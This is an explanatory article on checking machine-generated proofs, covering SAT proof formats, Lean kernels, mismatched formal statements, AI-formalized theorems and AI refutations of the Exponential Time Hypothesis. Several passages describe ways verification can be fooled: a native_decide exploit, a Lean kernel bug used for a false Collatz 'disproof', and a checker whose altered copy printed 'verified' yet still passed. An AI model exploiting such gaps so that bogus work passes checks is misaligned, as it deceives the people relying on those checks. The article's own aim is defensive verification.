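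Lean's part in the scheme has held up better. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind test in which only 6.5 per cent of 200 proposed solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". But writing the Lean proof can still be difficult. Aristotle needed only two attempts for the Ramsey theorem, but *LeanMarathon*, which presents a competing system, reports that Aristotle failed on two research papers about Erdős problems after tens of hours. LeanMarathon's proof for one of those papers has more than 8,500 lines.

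Heule also expected people to keep doing the creative part of the work. Six months later an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture without human help, which is strong evidence against his view as a general rule. People did more for the Ramsey result, where they chose the question, guessed that the graphs would be circulant and decided which of ChatGPT's ideas to pursue.

In the same interview, Heule argued that mathematicians overvalue understanding and undervalue trust, and recalled that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had called the Pythagorean triples proof "the most disgusting proof ever". The Ramsey theorem offers both understanding and trust, since it has an argument that fits on about a page and a Lean proof. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) is closer to the kind of result Heule wants people to accept. It shows that random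 3-SAT formulas with more than 4.268 clauses per variable are almost always unsatisfiable. Language models developed the argument and wrote the numerical programs and the Lean proof. The author doesn't claim that anyone has independently checked every step. Lean has checked the proof, but people still have to check its definitions.

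## Checking that a machine's answer is a proof

A reader can check a colouring directly, whatever program produced it, but they need a record of the solver's reasoning to check a claim that no colouring exists. For the numbers 1 to 5, that record is short enough to follow by hand.

### A proof file, line by line

For the five-number formula, the proof file consists of two lines:

```
-1 0
0
```

Here −1 stands for "not x1", and a 0 ends the clause. The second line has nothing before the 0, so it is the empty clause.

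To check each of the two lines, a checker assumes that the new clause is false and runs unit propagation on the original clauses and the lines it has already accepted. If this makes a clause false, the assumption was impossible, so the new clause must hold. This test is called reverse unit propagation. The table below applies it to both lines. It numbers the twelve clauses of the original formula row by row, so (x1 or x2) is clause 1, (not x1 or not x2) is clause 2 and (not x2 or not x3 or not x5) is clause 12.

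| Checking "not x1" | Checking the empty clause |
|---|---|
| Assume x1 is true | Line 1 makes x1 false |
| Clause 2 makes x2 false | Clause 1 makes x2 true |
| Clause 9 makes x4 true | Clause 10 makes x4 false |
| Clause 6 makes x3 false | Clause 5 makes x3 true |
| Clause 8 makes x5 false | Clause 7 makes x5 true |
| Clause 11 is broken | Clause 12 is broken |

The checker never has to choose a value, so it can be a much simpler program than the solver. It also catches mistakes. If a faulty solver, working on the numbers 1 to 4, wrote the line "not x2", the checker would assume that x2 is true. That makes 1 and 4 blue and 3 red, and every clause holds, so the checker would reject the line.

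### DRAT and LRAT

Real solvers learn millions of clauses, and a checker that kept them all would become very slow. The DRAT format therefore lets the solver mark clauses for deletion. It also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula. For example, a solver can introduce a new variable y to stand for "x1 and x3 are both true", and write the clause (y or not x1 or not x3). Any solution to the formula can be extended to satisfy this clause by choosing a suitable value for y, so the clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. To test such a line, the checker picks one entry, here y, and resolves the new clause with every clause that contains the negation of that entry. Each result must pass the propagation test. No clause contains "not y" yet, so this line passes.

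A DRAT file doesn't identify the clauses that propagate, so the checker has to search for them. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced the LRAT format, which lists them in order:

```
13 -1 0 2 9 6 8 11 0
14 0 13 1 10 5 7 12 0
```

The first line adds "not x1" as clause 13, and the numbers after the first 0 are the clauses from the left column of the table. A checker only has to look up each one and confirm that it forces a value or, for the last one, that it is broken. Usually, a fast program reads the DRAT file, finds these hints and writes an LRAT file, which a second program checks. An error in the fast program can at worst make the second program reject a good proof.

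The proof checker could also contain errors, so developers prove it correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes an LRAT checker with a formal proof that if it accepts, its input file contains a formula with no solution. The same project found errors in three existing proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, and wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from solvers such as z3. AI agents wrote all of the project's code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications. In an early version of the checker, the formal proof did not cover the step that prints the verdict, so a copy deliberately altered to print "verified" for every bad proof still passed verification.

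The SAT Competition's main track requires a proof for each "unsatisfiable" answer. Under the 2026 rules, entrants must write the proof to a file in a format that one of the organisers' verified checkers can handle.

### What checking costs

Checking Heule's five-colour proof of 2017 took longer than solving the problem, but hints written into proofs have since made checking faster. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT proof, which includes such hints, is now faster than solving the formula with CaDiCaL. *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) compared proofs with and without hints on formulas that encode the search for small number systems that obey the school rules for sums, products and powers but break one further identity. Checking took less time and memory than solving when the solver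 wrote hints, but not when it wrote DRAT proofs, which have none.

*Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (2026) measured both stages of checking for symmetry-breaking proofs. On formulas from the 2025 competition, the first stage took about 16 seconds on average, and the second, a check with hints, took about 1.5 seconds. Philipp's checker was about as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread and needed 38% of its time on eight threads, although these timings come from one busy laptop.

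CaDiCaL has been able to write the hints itself since version 1.7.0. This let Heule and Scheucher check the hexagon proof during the search, which they found added little time. In the 2026 competition, SAtRes entered a version of its parallel solver with the same kind of live checking, and it did much worse than the group's main entry. That version also ran CaDiCaL instead of the faster Kissat, so checking may account for only part of the difference.

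Checking proofs is still slow for problems where the goal is to find the best solution. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that checking took a median of about 43 times as long as solving. The checker finished 485 of 695 proofs, and nearly all the others reached a ten-hour limit. The researchers had not tried to make the checking fast.

### What a checked file leaves open

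Even with a checked proof file, the encoding, the symmetry-breaking clauses and the list of cubes need separate checks. For the empty hexagon problem, Heule and Scheucher checked the cubes but only sketched the argument linking the formula to the geometry, and the sketch had several gaps.

Bernardo Subercaseaux and five colleagues, including Heule, filled these gaps in 2024 using the proof assistant Lean. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* defines an empty hexagon using concepts from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Six points in a set form an empty hexagon if none of them lies in the region spanned by the other five and no other point in the set lies in the region spanned by all six. The central theorem is that any set of 30 points with no three on a line and no empty hexagon would give values that satisfy the formula. Since the formula has no solution, no such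 set exists.

The Lean proof first shows that six points form an empty hexagon exactly when all 20 triangles among them are empty. It then shows that which points lie in which triangles depends only on whether each triple of points turns clockwise or counterclockwise. The formula's basic variables represent these directions.

The symmetry breaking needed the most care. The formula assumes that the points run from left to right and that the others are in counterclockwise order around the first. To justify these assumptions, the proof rotates the plane until no two points have the same x-coordinate and moves the leftmost point to the origin. It then sends every other point (x, y) to (y/x, 1/x), which preserves the orientation of every triple among them. After sorting these points, and reflecting them if necessary, it puts the first point back, far to the left and high up.

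The encoder is itself a Lean program, so the theorem applies to the exact formula given to the solver. The team solved the 312,418 cases again, in about 25,900 processor hours, while the verified checker cake_lpr checked each proof as the solver wrote it. A separate formula confirmed in 20 seconds that the cases cover every possibility. Lean did not repeat the search, so a reader has to trust cake_lpr as well as Lean, and the transfer of the formula from Lean to cake_lpr. With a small change to the formula and one more solver run, the same Lean code also proves that 17 points always include a convex hexagon.

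### The Lean kernel and its axioms

Lean accepts a proof only if its kernel, a small program, has checked every step. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One treats two statements that imply each other as equal, and another lets a mathematician choose an element from any non-empty collection. The third makes related objects equal when a mathematician groups them together, as with 1/2 and 2/4. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Any unproved step, which Lean marks with the word `sorry`, also appears in that list.

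The tactic `native_decide` lets compiled code settle a calculation, so the proof depends on the compiler too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave an empty result by its logical definition but the whole text when compiled, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. Lean showed the proof as complete, but the printed list of axioms included a fourth, added by `native_decide`.

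A bug in the kernel is worse, because the list of axioms doesn't reveal it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, eventually leads from every positive whole number to 1. The proof exploited a check missing from the kernel, and it also passed nanoda, an independent checker.

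Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, points out that the proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. The copy of nanoda that accepted the proof was out of date, so the case shows only that a second checker has to be kept up to date.

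Lean's developers have since proved a kernel correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The official kernel checked the correctness proof, and the compiler could still introduce errors, so the team also made a version in a different programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people turned to con-leche to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

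### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No kernel can check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A true statement that is much easier than the intended one is more dangerous, because unlike a false statement it can have a proof.

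Erdős problem 124 asks about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of several fixed numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev of Harmonic gave it to the company's system Aristotle, which found a solution and proved it in Lean within hours. Tao, quoted on Hacker News, explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Without that hypothesis, the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion.

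Brown's criterion applies to a list of whole numbers in increasing order, starting with 1. If no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. When the list consists of the powers of 3, 4 and 7, the powers of 3 below any term x add up to at least (x − 1)/2, those of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3 and those of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6. These fractions add up to x − 1, so the criterion holds. The argument depends on each set of powers starting at 1, so the criterion does not apply to the harder version of the problem, which leaves out the 1s.

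Lean had made no mistake, and Alexeev may not have made one either. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Alexeev described the formal statement as faithful to the conjecture "stated on this page" [Bloom's website]. The website's wording already lacked the hypothesis. On the day the news spread, Buzzard posted in Nguyễn's (2025) discussion thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asking for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement before people got excited.

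The results that OpenAI released in October 2026 raise the same question on a larger scale. Complete Lean proofs exist for 42 per cent of the 372 problems, but four days after the release Leech and colleagues found that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the originals. Buzzard counted 290 results with some Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining statements are wrong.

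Small projects have the same problem. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen of the site's descriptions had overstated what the files proved.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem if the formal statement is right, since any valid proof is enough. But a reader who wants to reuse a step from the written argument couldn't rely on Lean to have checked that step.

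A good procedure fixes the statement before anyone looks for a proof. Lean's developers maintain Comparator, a tool that takes one file with the trusted statement and another with the proposed proof. According to its Lean documentation, the user also lists the axioms the proof may use and can add nanoda as a second kernel. Epoch AI uses Comparator for a benchmark of open Erdős conjectures. Most of the benchmark's formal statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had none, a program wrote the statement and Bloom compared it with the original problem.

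### Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups

In 2024, Buzzard expected that formalizing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take at least five years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents did it in eleven days in August 2026, using about six billion output tokens (pieces of words). People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally set priorities. The agents checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, which exposed several false ones early.

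The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to formalize the theorem in 24 days.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
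| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Difficulties found in published proofs | none established | 34 noteworthy ones |

The most serious of the 34 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, reports that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, therefore took another route. The Fermat row lists no errors, but it covers only the selected parts of the Lean code that Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare with the papers behind it.

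The finished code is hard to build, update and reuse. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while compiling the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Even on a machine that size, a full build takes nearly six hours, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. When the team moved to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, it had to repair 5,672 of the 29,511 main proof files individually. Many of the famous theorems along the way appear only in the special cases the proof needs and, according to the project's notes, should not be cited as the general results.

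The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier to check than that of the classification. It takes a few lines, and Comparator confirmed that the proved version matches a reference file that uses only Mathlib. The classification needs definitions of all the groups on its list, which take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. The proof rules out a faulty definition that removes a group from the list, since the theorem would then be false, but not one that lets in extra groups, which would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

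### Insight or trust

Timothy Gowers called the Pythagorean triples proof disgusting, expressing an old objection to such work. A person who read all 200 terabytes would still not know why the colourings stop at 7,824. Heule did not dispute that the proof lacks insight, but he told Quanta Magazine that no living mathematician understands all of mathematics anyway. He argued that people rely on colleagues who have checked a particular piece and then build on it, and that a machine-checked proof gives them a better basis for this than most proofs on paper.

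The Unbalanced Group Theorem supports Heule, because specialists relied on a faulty published argument for a central theorem until a computer exposed the fault. But someone still has to understand the statement before a formal proof can be trusted, as problem 124 showed. Heule's point about building on checked results holds less well for the Fermat project. Its final theorem is certain, but mathematicians who want to use the general theorems along the way still need the human papers. Gowers's objection therefore remains strong for anyone who hopes to learn something from a proof, though it is a weak reason to doubt the result.

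### A checklist for a claimed proof

A reader who receives a claimed proof can go through these checks in order. The first three need no special software and would have caught the mismatch in problem 124.

1. Work out what kind of claim it is. If the answer is an object, such as a colouring or a counterexample, check the object directly against the original question. How the machine found it doesn't matter.
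2. Find the original problem, preferably in the papers that posed it, and compare the hypotheses. If the versions differ, find out which one the proof settles.
3. Read the formal statement or the encoding, including every definition that doesn't come from an established library. Try zero, empty sets and small cases with known answers.
4. For a SAT result, run a verified checker on the proof file. Then look for a check that the cases cover everything and for a proof that the encoding and the symmetry breaking are correct.
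5. For a Lean result, compile the code from source, in an isolated environment if a machine wrote it.
6. Print the axioms of the main theorem. Anything beyond the standard three needs an explanation.
7. Run an up-to-date second kernel, and use Comparator if a trusted version of the statement exists.
8. If there is no formal proof, find out which specialists other than the authors have read the argument, and whether it depends on other unchecked results.
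9. Before reusing a step from the written proof, check that step separately, even if Lean has accepted the theorem.

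## What NP-hardness rules out and what it leaves open

SAT solvers have settled large instances of NP-hard problems, but this does not show that the problems are no longer hard. NP-hardness concerns how the worst-case time grows over all inputs, so solving any one instance cannot confirm or contradict it.

### One formula and all formulas

The formula for colouring the numbers 1 to 7,825 is known to be unsatisfiable, so someone could write a program that compares its input with this formula, prints "unsatisfiable" if they match and otherwise tries every assignment. The program would be correct on all inputs and very fast on this one. The same trick works for any finite list of formulas, so only an infinite family can be hard in the sense of complexity theory.

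Nobody knows whether P equals NP. If it does, some algorithm solves every formula in a polynomial number of steps. If it doesn't, then for any polynomial bound, every correct algorithm exceeds that bound on infinitely many formulas. Solving a million formulas wouldn't settle the question, and neither would finding a formula that no existing solver can solve.

NP-hardness also leaves open how fast the worst-case running time grows. Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem could take n^(log n), 2^√n or 2^n steps in the worst case. For n = 1,000,000 these are about 2^397, 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. For example, finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them in a graph drawn without crossing edges is NP-hard, but an algorithm solves it in 2^O(√n) steps, where O(√n) means at most some fixed multiple of √n. To narrow down the growth rate further, theorists needed a stronger assumption than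 P ≠ NP.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Trying every assignment to n variables takes 2^n steps, but 3-SAT can easily be solved a little faster. Each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables, so an algorithm that branches clause by clause has at most seven branches for every three variables, or about 1.913^n in total. The consultant John D. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that an algorithm from 1985 lowered the base to the golden ratio, about 1.618. By 2019 a randomised algorithm had lowered it to about 1.307.

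In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements cannot continue all the way to 1. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a fixed c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Since 1.307^n equals 2^(0.386n), c can be at most 0.386. ETH implies that P and NP differ, because 2^(cn) eventually exceeds every polynomial.

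Theorists used ETH mainly to show that other problems are slow to solve. A standard translation turns a 3-SAT formula into a graph that has a valid colouring with three colours exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The number of vertices, n, is proportional to the number of variables and clauses. If three-colouring had an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than n, 3-SAT would have a similarly fast one. The sparsification lemma deals with formulas that have too many clauses. For graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges, the known translations square the size, so ETH ruled out only algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The known 2^O(√n) algorithms match that limit.

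Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives further examples. Finding k vertices that are all joined to one another takes about n^k steps if a program tries every group, and under ETH no algorithm can do much better as k grows. A stronger conjecture, SETH, held that no algorithm could take far fewer than 2^n steps when clauses have many entries. SETH also had consequences for problems in P. For example, a program can search n lists of bits for two that never have a 1 in the same position by comparing all pairs, which takes about n² steps. Under SETH, no algorithm could reduce this to, say, n^1.99 steps once the lists are long enough. Paturi (2018), in *Genesis of ETH and SETH*, credited such conjectures with explaining why people could not improve the algorithms for a wide variety of problems.

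### The refutations of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted ETH. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output.

Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula, which also shows whether there are any. For clauses of any fixed length, they take

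2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. To see why this refutes ETH, divide the exponent by n, which leaves log log n / √log n. With logarithms to base 2, this is 8/16 for n = 2^256, 10/32 for n = 2^1024 and 16/256 for n = 2^65536. It falls towards 0, so for any c, and whatever the fixed multiple hidden in the O, the exponent eventually drops below cn. SETH is false too, because it implies ETH.

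Both results have Lean proofs. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The weaker bound still refutes ETH, because its exponent is eventually smaller than cn for every constant c > 0. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result.

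### How the algorithm counts solutions

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the easiest explanation of OpenAI's method. If a formula's variables fell into two groups with no clause linking them, a program could count the solutions for each group and multiply the results. For 100 variables split evenly, that would mean checking twice 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the method gradually changes the formula until it does, then works out the original formula's count.

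Their example has two clauses, (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3). Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Each clause scores 1 if it holds and 0 if not, so the product of the scores, summed over all assignments, is the number of solutions. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the score of the second clause is x2 + x3 − x2·x3. Replacing x2 in this formula, but not in the first clause, with the mixture (1 − T)·x2 + T·x3 changes the total to 5 − 2T.

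We can find the total at T = 0 without this formula if we know that the total is a straight line in T. At T = 1 the second clause depends only on x3, so the two clauses share no variables and can be counted separately. The first has three solutions in x1 and x2 and the second has one in x3, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope at T = 1 also comes from small separate counts. The score of the second clause changes at the rate (x3 − x2)(1 − x3), which equals −x2(1 − x3) because x3(1 − x3) is always 0. Two solutions of the first clause have x2 true, and one value of x3 is false, so the slope is −(2 × 1) = −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore raises the total from 3 to 5.

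In a large formula the total is a polynomial of high degree, so the algorithm needs its value and several rates of change at many settings of T. No setting removes every link between groups, so the algorithm lets some clauses depend on a summary of another group, such as how many of its variables are true, and goes through all combinations of the summaries' values. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries. Using fewer settings of T requires more rates of change, which soon take a long time to compute. The difficult part of the proof is keeping the time spent on counting, summaries and rates of change far below 2^n.

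This version has (log log n)² in the exponent. The sharper bound comes from an appendix of OpenAI's paper, which combines small tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm also works on a network of tables. Ruhollah Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that the algorithm rewrites the tests for whether tables agree on shared bits as a sum of terms that take less computation, some with minus signs. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the smaller network.

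### Simpler proofs and the expert examination

Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter, simpler proofs with weaker bounds. Kintali proves that for every fixed ε above 0, 3-SAT can be solved in 2^(εn) steps, times a polynomial that depends on ε. This contradicts ETH, since c would have to be smaller than every such ε. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's paper.

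Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that in November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. They say the main ideas are their own and acknowledge using ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions and work out proof sketches. So the result no longer rests on a long machine-written manuscript that few people have read.

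OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to examine its proof, and *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* invited other theorists to take part. On 7 November the news report *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the outcome as pending, but specialists already treated ETH as false, including in papers published that month. Fortnow had not checked the proof personally but thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast". The examiners' verdict is unlikely to change this view, because two companies have produced Lean proofs and Szeider has checked what OpenAI's formal statement means. The examiners' remaining work is mostly to understand the method and to check the sharper bound, which OpenAI's Lean proof does not cover.

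### Why SAT solvers gain nothing

The new bound is better than 1.307^n only for enormous formulas. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and logarithms are base 2, the new algorithm is faster once log log n / √log n falls below 0.386. That happens at about n = 2^560, a number with 169 digits, where the ratio is 9.13/23.66. OpenAI's paper uses natural logarithms, which would move the crossing to about 2^261, or nearly 4 × 10^78 variables.

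Dias and Lima calculated that, with natural logarithms and a hidden multiple of 3, the bound would beat even plain exhaustive search only beyond about 10^126 variables. With a multiple of 10, it would do so only beyond about 10^3517. They traced the constants through OpenAI's appendix and found a multiple of about 600,000 for random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold where solutions disappear.

Szeider asked when the algorithm first does anything other than exhaustive search. OpenAI's sharper algorithm takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of variables plus clauses, rounds it up and uses its new method only if the result is at least 2^17, or 131,072. Otherwise it adds up all the assignments one by one. It therefore uses exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses combined, a number with 39,457 digits. The algorithm in the main text of the paper needs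 at least 2^(10^10) variables before it does anything else.

| Algorithm | Compared with | Size needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| New bound, hidden multiple of 1, base-2 logarithms | 1.307^n | about 2^560 variables |
| OpenAI, appendix | exhaustive search | at least 2^131071 variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, main text | exhaustive search | at least 2^(10^10) variables |
| Anthropic, as many clauses as variables | best earlier algorithms | about 2^33858 clauses |
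| The same, improved by Majdoddin | best earlier algorithms | about 2^420 clauses |

The rows for actual algorithms give lower limits, so the true sizes may be larger. Majdoddin's improvements, made with Claude's help, lower the estimate for Anthropic's algorithm on general 3-SAT from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), which is still far out of reach. Majdoddin also proved, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm of the same general design can win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. A practical version would therefore need a new idea, not just better constants.

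The method also does not use the structure that makes many formulas easy. In the chain of clauses (x1 or not x2), (x2 or not x3) and so on, once one variable is false, all later ones must be false. A chain of n variables therefore has exactly n + 1 solutions, and a program can count them in linear time. Dias and Lima prove that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that works directly with clauses takes at least 2^(n^(1/3)) steps on such chains, up to a constant in the exponent.

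### What survives without ETH

Hundreds of published lower bounds assumed ETH. Their proofs are still valid, but because ETH is false, they no longer establish their conclusions, which may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the bounds hold in a slightly weaker form under a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. The paper proves this conjecture equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with an exponent of n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't refute this, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n. Under ETH, no algorithm for three-colouring a graph with n vertices could have an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Under the 1990 conjecture, none can have an exponent of n^0.99. For the problems on graphs without crossings, the conjecture rules out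 exponents of n to any fixed power below 1/2.

Some conclusions that rested on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) have been overturned. The Cluster Editing problem is to add or remove at most k edges so that a graph splits into separate groups, with an edge between every two vertices in the same group. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen had conjectured that a subexponential algorithm exists, whose exponent would grow more slowly than k, and other researchers had refuted the conjecture by assuming ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves the conjecture by transferring the speed of any 3-SAT algorithm to Cluster Editing.

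Other problems gain nothing, because translating them to 3-SAT takes too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solution must be a connected set of vertices. A natural formula for connectedness uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new bound grows like n·√log n·log log n, which is worse than trying all 2^n sets. The same obstacle affects the travelling salesman problem and Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. (Another manuscript in OpenAI's earlier October release, on Fortnow's list, does improve Subset Sum slightly, from about 2^(0.5n) steps to 2^(0.49n).) Fortnow points out that subexponential algorithms for everything in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the power of n itself shrinks to 0. The new algorithms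 are far slower than that, and P = NP would require an even faster algorithm.

### The Unique Games theorem and approximate answers

Many people who face an NP-hard problem would settle for a nearly optimal solution. A second result from October 2026 limits how close to optimal an algorithm can guarantee its answer will be. Subhash Khot conjectured it in 2002, and OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, on 6 October.

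In a unique game, every variable takes one of k values, and every constraint links two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. For example, suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, with addition modulo 3, and the constraints are y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 2. Any two of these constraints can hold together, but all three would require x = x + 4, which is impossible because 4 equals 1 modulo 3.

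If all the constraints of a game can be satisfied together, finding the values is easy. An algorithm can choose a value for one variable, follow the constraints to the others, and start again with a different value if it reaches a contradiction. For a connected game this takes at most k attempts, one for each possible value of the first variable. But if even one constraint in a hundred has to be broken, the algorithm may follow a broken one early and get every later value wrong. By Khot's conjecture, now a theorem, it is NP-hard for large enough k to distinguish games in which 99 per cent of the constraints can be satisfied from games in which at most 1 per cent can. The same is true for any other percentages below 100 and above 0.

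The theorem matters because researchers had already derived many other results from the conjecture. As Scott Aaronson (2026) summarises them in *The Mathocalypse*, for a whole range of problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique that replaces yes/no choices with directions in space. One of these problems is dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. A random division gets half of all the edges on average. A 1995 algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson, based on semidefinite programming, guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. Guaranteeing any more has now been proved NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P equals NP.

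A related result shows why the details of the game matter. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that Dor Minzer of MIT heard a rumour on 11 September that OpenAI was about to publish. Three days later, Minzer and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof about games in which a value at one end of a constraint may allow four at the other. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) explains that, as a consequence, it is NP-hard to colour a graph with any fixed number of colours larger than three, even if the graph has a valid colouring with three. Unique games couldn't give this result directly, because all the constraints in such a graph can be satisfied together, and unique games with that property are easy to solve. OpenAI's release also included a stronger result, for games in which one value allows two.

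Experts did not expect the proof so soon. In January, Bill Gasarch still expected it to take another ten to twenty years (*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, 2026). The proof was also hard to read. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, compared the text to the writing of "someone who's on psychedelics". Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version and got one.

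The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every input. A program may still find divisions within 1 per cent of the maximum on a particular user's graphs. The theorem also doesn't imply that the worst cases take 2^(cn) steps, since NP-hardness doesn't determine how fast the number of steps grows.

### Worst-case theory and solver practice

Before October 2026 most theorists believed that some 3-SAT formulas of every large size need exponential time. During that period a solver still settled the empty hexagon formula, which has 2^75110 possible assignments. Theorists have since learned that the belief was wrong, but this has not changed how long the hexagon formula takes to solve.

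Solver results have just as little effect on the theory. Even a solver that succeeded on every formula anyone ever gave it could be exponentially slow on formulas that nobody has written down. Failures are also poor evidence of worst-case hardness, since clause learning can fail on the formulas about even and odd numbers of true values mentioned earlier, which are easy with the right method. People can only find out which formulas are hard in practice by running solvers on them.

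## Testing a claim that hard instances are solved routinely

Many specialists have concluded from years of running solvers that most formulas from industry are easy. The organisers of the 2025 SAT Competition wrote in their call that many hardware and software verification problems that once seemed out of reach "can now be handled routinely". According to Szeider, such formulas have millions of clauses and variables. Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi used the phrase "unreasonable effectiveness" in the title of a 2021 book chapter on SAT solvers because worst-case theory gives no reason to expect this success.

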